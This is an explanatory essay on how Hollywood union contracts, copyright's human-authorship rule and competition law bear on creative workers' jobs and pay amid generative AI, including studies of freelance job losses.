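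If a studio hires an actor for one day and then uses her replica in scenes that would have taken her four more days to film, the studio normally owes her for those four days too. The studio must estimate the number of days in good faith. It owes nothing extra for small changes, such as moving her from the front seat of a car to the back in a scene she has already filmed.

The timing of consent may matter more than the money. When a studio hires an actor, it generally can't ask her to agree to the use of her replica in other films, except for projects planned together, such as a trilogy. An actor who needs the job would probably sign whatever came with it, so this rule gives her a real chance to refuse.

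The terms on synthetic performers are weaker. Under the 2023 contract, a studio could use one after giving notice and bargaining, even if it paid nothing. In 2026 the studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. They must now show that a synthetic performer adds significant value, even compared with a replica of a real actor. An arbitrator may have to decide whether a smaller budget counts as value to a film. The rule has some force because the union can seek damages larger than a human actor's pay. A studio that risked only the ordinary fee would lose nothing by breaking the rule.

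The 2026 contract also bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if the actor could have refused the work. Without this rule, a studio might finish its films with replicas of the striking actors, and the union would lose the bargaining power that won it the other terms.

### What both contracts leave open on training

In 2023 neither union won a ban on AI training or payment for it. The WGA reserved the right to argue that its contract or the law already prohibits using writers' material for training. SAG-AFTRA got regular meetings to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for recordings used to train systems that create synthetic performers.

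The new contracts add a duty to tell the union about certain licences. According to WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026), a company must give notice when it licenses scripts for training, but only if the licence meets all of these conditions:

1. The company is paid for it.
2. The AI developer is not affiliated with the company.
3. The AI system is commercially available to the public.
4. The purpose is to create new outputs.

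Under this clause, a studio that trained a private model on its own library would not have to notify the guild. Nor, apparently, would Amazon MGM Studios if it passed scripts to Amazon's AI developers, because they belong to the same group. After a notice, the guild can ask for a confidential meeting about the licence, including any payment to writers, but the company doesn't have to pay them. The actors have almost identical terms. The directors' union also won a duty of transparency about training licences and an employer-funded retraining programme, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, a note from Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers.

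The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the guild's summary "fairly light" on AI. Healthcare was a more urgent concern. The guild expects the deal to add at least $321 million to its health fund over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. A union's bargaining power is limited, so using it to secure health insurance leaves less for negotiating over AI training.

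Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three, until the middle of 2030. AI can change a lot in four years. A contract of that length signed in spring 2022 would have predated ChatGPT and still been in force in early 2026. Members still accepted the terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 90% of the actors who voted approved their contract, though only about 19% of those eligible voted.

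### The case for labour law over copyright

Cory Doctorow, a novelist who advises the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that a new right over AI training would do little for creative workers because they would have to sign it away. A handful of publishers, studios and labels buy most creative work. If the law let writers charge for training, Doctorow expects each of these companies to add a clause to its standard contract claiming that right, and a writer who refused would have few other buyers. He compares giving creators new rights to giving a bullied child extra lunch money, which the bullies will also take. He and the law professor Rebecca Giblin made the wider argument in *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022). They point out that over the past forty years copyright has become longer and broader and the media companies have grown, while creators' share of the income has shrunk. Instead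 of creating a new right, Doctorow would extend sectoral bargaining to other creative workers.

His argument is convincing for future contracts with large buyers. It is weaker for older books whose contracts don't mention training, because a new right over them might stay with the authors until a publisher found a reason to renegotiate. Authors also received half or more of most awards in the Anthropic settlement. And lawmakers can create rights that nobody can sign away, such as American authors' right to cancel a copyright transfer after 35 years. SAG-AFTRA's contract similarly restricts when consent can be given, which suggests that workers with less bargaining power can keep a right to refuse if a union or a statute limits when and how they may give it up.

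The law professor Tang argues in *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy* (2025) that copyright already works as labour policy, which scholars have mostly failed to notice. For example, its rules on works made for hire and on cancelling transfers divide ownership between workers and firms. She doesn't want labour law to replace copyright. Scholars usually judge copyright only by whether it encourages enough new works, but Tang points out that this test is of little use once AI can produce works almost without limit. She disagrees with scholars who conclude that cheap creation reduces the need for copyright. She argues that the people who used to do the creating are under more pressure than ever, and that the law should count harm to them as well as the supply of works.

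Tang judges a right by whether the worker or the firm would gain from it, so she does not always favour stronger rights. Her example from competition law is the 2022 judgment that stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster. The government won by showing that the merger would hurt authors, who would have had fewer publishers bidding for their books. Publishers and authors had opposite interests in that case, although publishers often claim to speak for authors. Tang sees a similar split over AI, since individual creators have sued developers and gone on strike while the film studios' trade association has praised the technology's potential.

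Mark MacCarthy argues in Brookings' *Copyright alone cannot protect the future of creative work* (2025) that the lasting conflict is between content companies and their own workers, not between those companies and AI developers. Studios and publishers will want to use AI to make new works more cheaply, and copyright doesn't govern how an owner divides work between people and machines. He suggests the writers' 2023 contract as a model for other industries.

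MacCarthy's claim fits Thomson Reuters and its editors, or a record label and its musicians, better than self-published novelists, who have no employer to bargain with and lose readers to strangers who use chatbots. He also thought judges were "highly unlikely" to accept market dilution, a theory Judge Chhabria endorsed the following month.

### Only humans can be authors

One rule of US copyright law gives companies a reason to keep employing people. The Copyright Office registers only works with a human author, and anyone may copy a work that has none. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule after the Office refused to register a picture that his "Creativity Machine" had made by itself. He lost in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence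 authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Court's refusal leaves the rule in place, but the Court could still consider it in a later case, according to *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

The rule matters to studios because they make their money from exclusive rights. If software wrote and animated a whole film, a rival could legally sell copies of it. Doctorow considers the rule one of the best protections that creative workers have, because studios dislike losing their exclusive rights even more than they dislike paying people. Tang would defend the rule openly as a way to protect workers. She finds the usual defence, that creation requires something uniquely human, unconvincing for an industry in which large teams make works for corporations.

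How many jobs the rule protects depends on how much human work the law requires. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) takes the view that prompts alone are not enough for copyright with current technology, because the user doesn't control how the system carries them out. The artist Jason Allen is testing this in court. He used hundreds of prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and says the Office applied the wrong standard when it refused to register the picture. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, the government replies that he could have registered his own Photoshop edits if he had given up any claim to the generated parts. The case was undecided when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* appeared in July 2026.

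The human contribution needed for copyright can be modest. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture made entirely of AI-generated pieces, because a person had selected and arranged them. The registration doesn't cover the individual pieces, but anyone who copied the whole picture would also copy the arrangement. Similarly, if a studio had people write the final script and edit the film, but used software to generate the sets, the crowds and most of the animation, pirates who posted the film online would still infringe its copyright. The requirement for human authorship therefore gives a studio a strong reason to employ a few people but much less reason to employ hundreds.

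Characters may be an exception, because a studio wants to sell toys and sequels long after a film's release. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a hugely popular cartoon character that somebody made with seven prompts. The character may belong to nobody. A studio that hopes to build a film series on a character therefore has good reason to pay a human designer.

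The rule against copyrighting AI output hardly matters for work with a short life. A café that needs a menu illustration, or an advertiser that needs a jingle for one campaign, loses little if others can copy it. The rule also may not last. MacCarthy accepts that it could force companies to keep their staff, but says that copyright is not meant to ensure full employment. He would let people own what they generate with sufficiently creative prompts, as a court in China has done, and expects US law to change eventually. If it did, studios would lose this reason to hire people, but the writers' contract would still require them to pay a writer in full for reworking an AI draft.

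### Freelancers and competition law

Screenwriters can bargain together because they are employees, and for the same reason the law treats the studio as the author of their scripts. Playwrights, by contrast, keep the copyright in their plays, so a theatre can't change a line without permission, but US law treats them as independent businesses. Their organisation, the Dramatists Guild, can recommend contract terms but can't call a strike to enforce them.

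Most illustrators, translators and novelists are in the playwrights' position. US competition law exempts employees' unions but generally not groups of independent contractors. If 500 illustrators agreed not to draw a book cover for less than $2,000, they could be sued for fixing prices. The law is not entirely settled. In 2022 an appeals court allowed jockeys in Puerto Rico to refuse together to race for low pay, even if they were independent contractors. Lawmakers can also change it. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines under which many self-employed people who work alone may bargain collectively under EU competition law. In the United States, MacCarthy notes, only 9.9% of workers belong to a union, and the share is even lower in the creative industries that AI is likely to affect most.

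Legal permission to bargain collectively would not be enough for everyone. Translators could bargain with a few large publishers, much as screenwriters do with studios. But a freelancer who writes product descriptions or designs logos may have fifty clients a year, mostly small businesses that no association represents. These freelancers would have no common employer or association to strike against when a client switches to a chatbot.

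### What has happened to freelance work

The clearest evidence of losses also comes from this kind of freelance work. Three studies published or updated in 2025 use records from online platforms where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them.

| Study | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hui and Reshef, *Is generative AI a job killer?* | Freelancers in more exposed occupations, such as copyediting, and those in less exposed ones, before and after new AI tools came out | 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings a month |
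| Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, *Who Is AI Replacing?* | About 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023; work that AI can easily do and work that needs more human input | 21% fewer posts for writing and coding within eight months of ChatGPT's release; 17% fewer for image work after image generators appeared |
| Teutloff and colleagues, *Winners and losers of generative AI* | Job posts in 116 groups of skills, sorted by whether AI could replace them | Demand for replaceable skills, such as writing and translation, 20% to 50% below its expected trend |

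The first result looks much milder than the other two, but it comes from tracking individual freelancers, while the others come from counting new job posts. Freelancers with regular clients may lose little work at first even when far fewer new jobs are posted, while beginners have trouble finding any. Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest fall in jobs lasting one to three weeks. They also found that demand grew for some skills that AI complements, and that demand for people to build chatbots nearly tripled, but this growth does little to help translators.

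Hui and Reshef found signs that freelancers with the best records lost more than others, perhaps because AI narrowed the gap between their work and an average freelancer's.

All three studies estimate differences between groups or from a trend, not absolute falls. For example, if posts for less exposed work rose by 10% while posts for writing fell by 13%, the relative drop would be 21%. Some clients may also have switched from posting writing jobs to posting other kinds, which would exaggerate the gap. But much of the evidence comes from the first year after ChatGPT's release, and today's models write and translate far better, so the losses could be much larger now.

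Platform jobs are also mostly short and low-paid, so they are weak evidence about book illustration or literary translation. The evidence for those trades comes mainly from surveys. In January 2024, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators who answered a survey by Britain's Society of Authors said they had already lost work to generative AI. In a University of Cambridge survey published in November 2025, 39% of 258 novelists said AI had already reduced their income. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such surveys, and a novelist can't easily tell why a book sold badly, so these percentages are probably too high for the professions as a whole.

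Neither copyright nor bargaining does much to protect the freelancers in the platform studies. A client who generates a product description with AI does not copy anyone's text, and no contract requires the client to hire a writer.

### Outside AI companies

The Hollywood contracts have a similar gap. They bind only the studios that sign them, not OpenAI, a foreign producer, or a teenager who makes films with a video generator. A strike hurts a company that needs the strikers, and an AI developer doesn't need screenwriters to keep selling its product. If audiences moved to films by producers outside the contracts, studios that honoured them would lose business, and union members would lose jobs even though no one had broken a contract.

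The contracts restrict how studios use AI but place no limit on what AI developers train or release. The strikes stopped most US film and television production for months, but they gave developers no reason to slow down.

The unions haven't given up on copyright because it can be enforced against companies outside their contracts. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to seven studio groups, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, and told them to sue AI companies that had trained on its members' scripts. The guild said its contract obliges the studios "to defend their copyrights on behalf of writers", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Writers union demands studios stop tech companies from using AI to train* (2024). Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney six months later, though they may have acted mainly to protect their characters. In October 2026 the WGA joined the actors',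 directors' and musicians' unions in a brief supporting the publishers and authors against OpenAI.

### How the two tools can work together

Screenwriters also depend on copyright for part of their pay. They receive residuals when films and programmes are reused, and studios can charge for that reuse because they hold exclusive rights. By the last year of the 2026 contract, the writer of a one-hour drama for Netflix will earn $93,895 in streaming residuals over three years. Tang argues more generally that in the unionised entertainment industry, copyright creates the market and labour contracts help determine workers' share of the money.

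Training licences could work the same way, with copyright making the AI developer pay the studio and the union contract giving writers a fixed share. The 2026 contracts are only a start. The guild will learn of some licences and can ask about the money, but a guaranteed percentage would be worth more. That percentage would also need to cover damages from lawsuits. The notice clause applies to licences, so a studio that won damages from an AI company might owe writers nothing under it.

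Novelists and illustrators would need a change in the law before they could bargain collectively. The Authors Guild has asked for an exemption from competition law so that copyright owners can negotiate jointly with AI companies. A broader exemption could let freelancers negotiate as a group with publishers over their share of licence fees and over whether publishers may use AI for translations and covers. Bargaining over covers would help illustrators even if courts rule that training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, because publishers could still agree to hire human illustrators.
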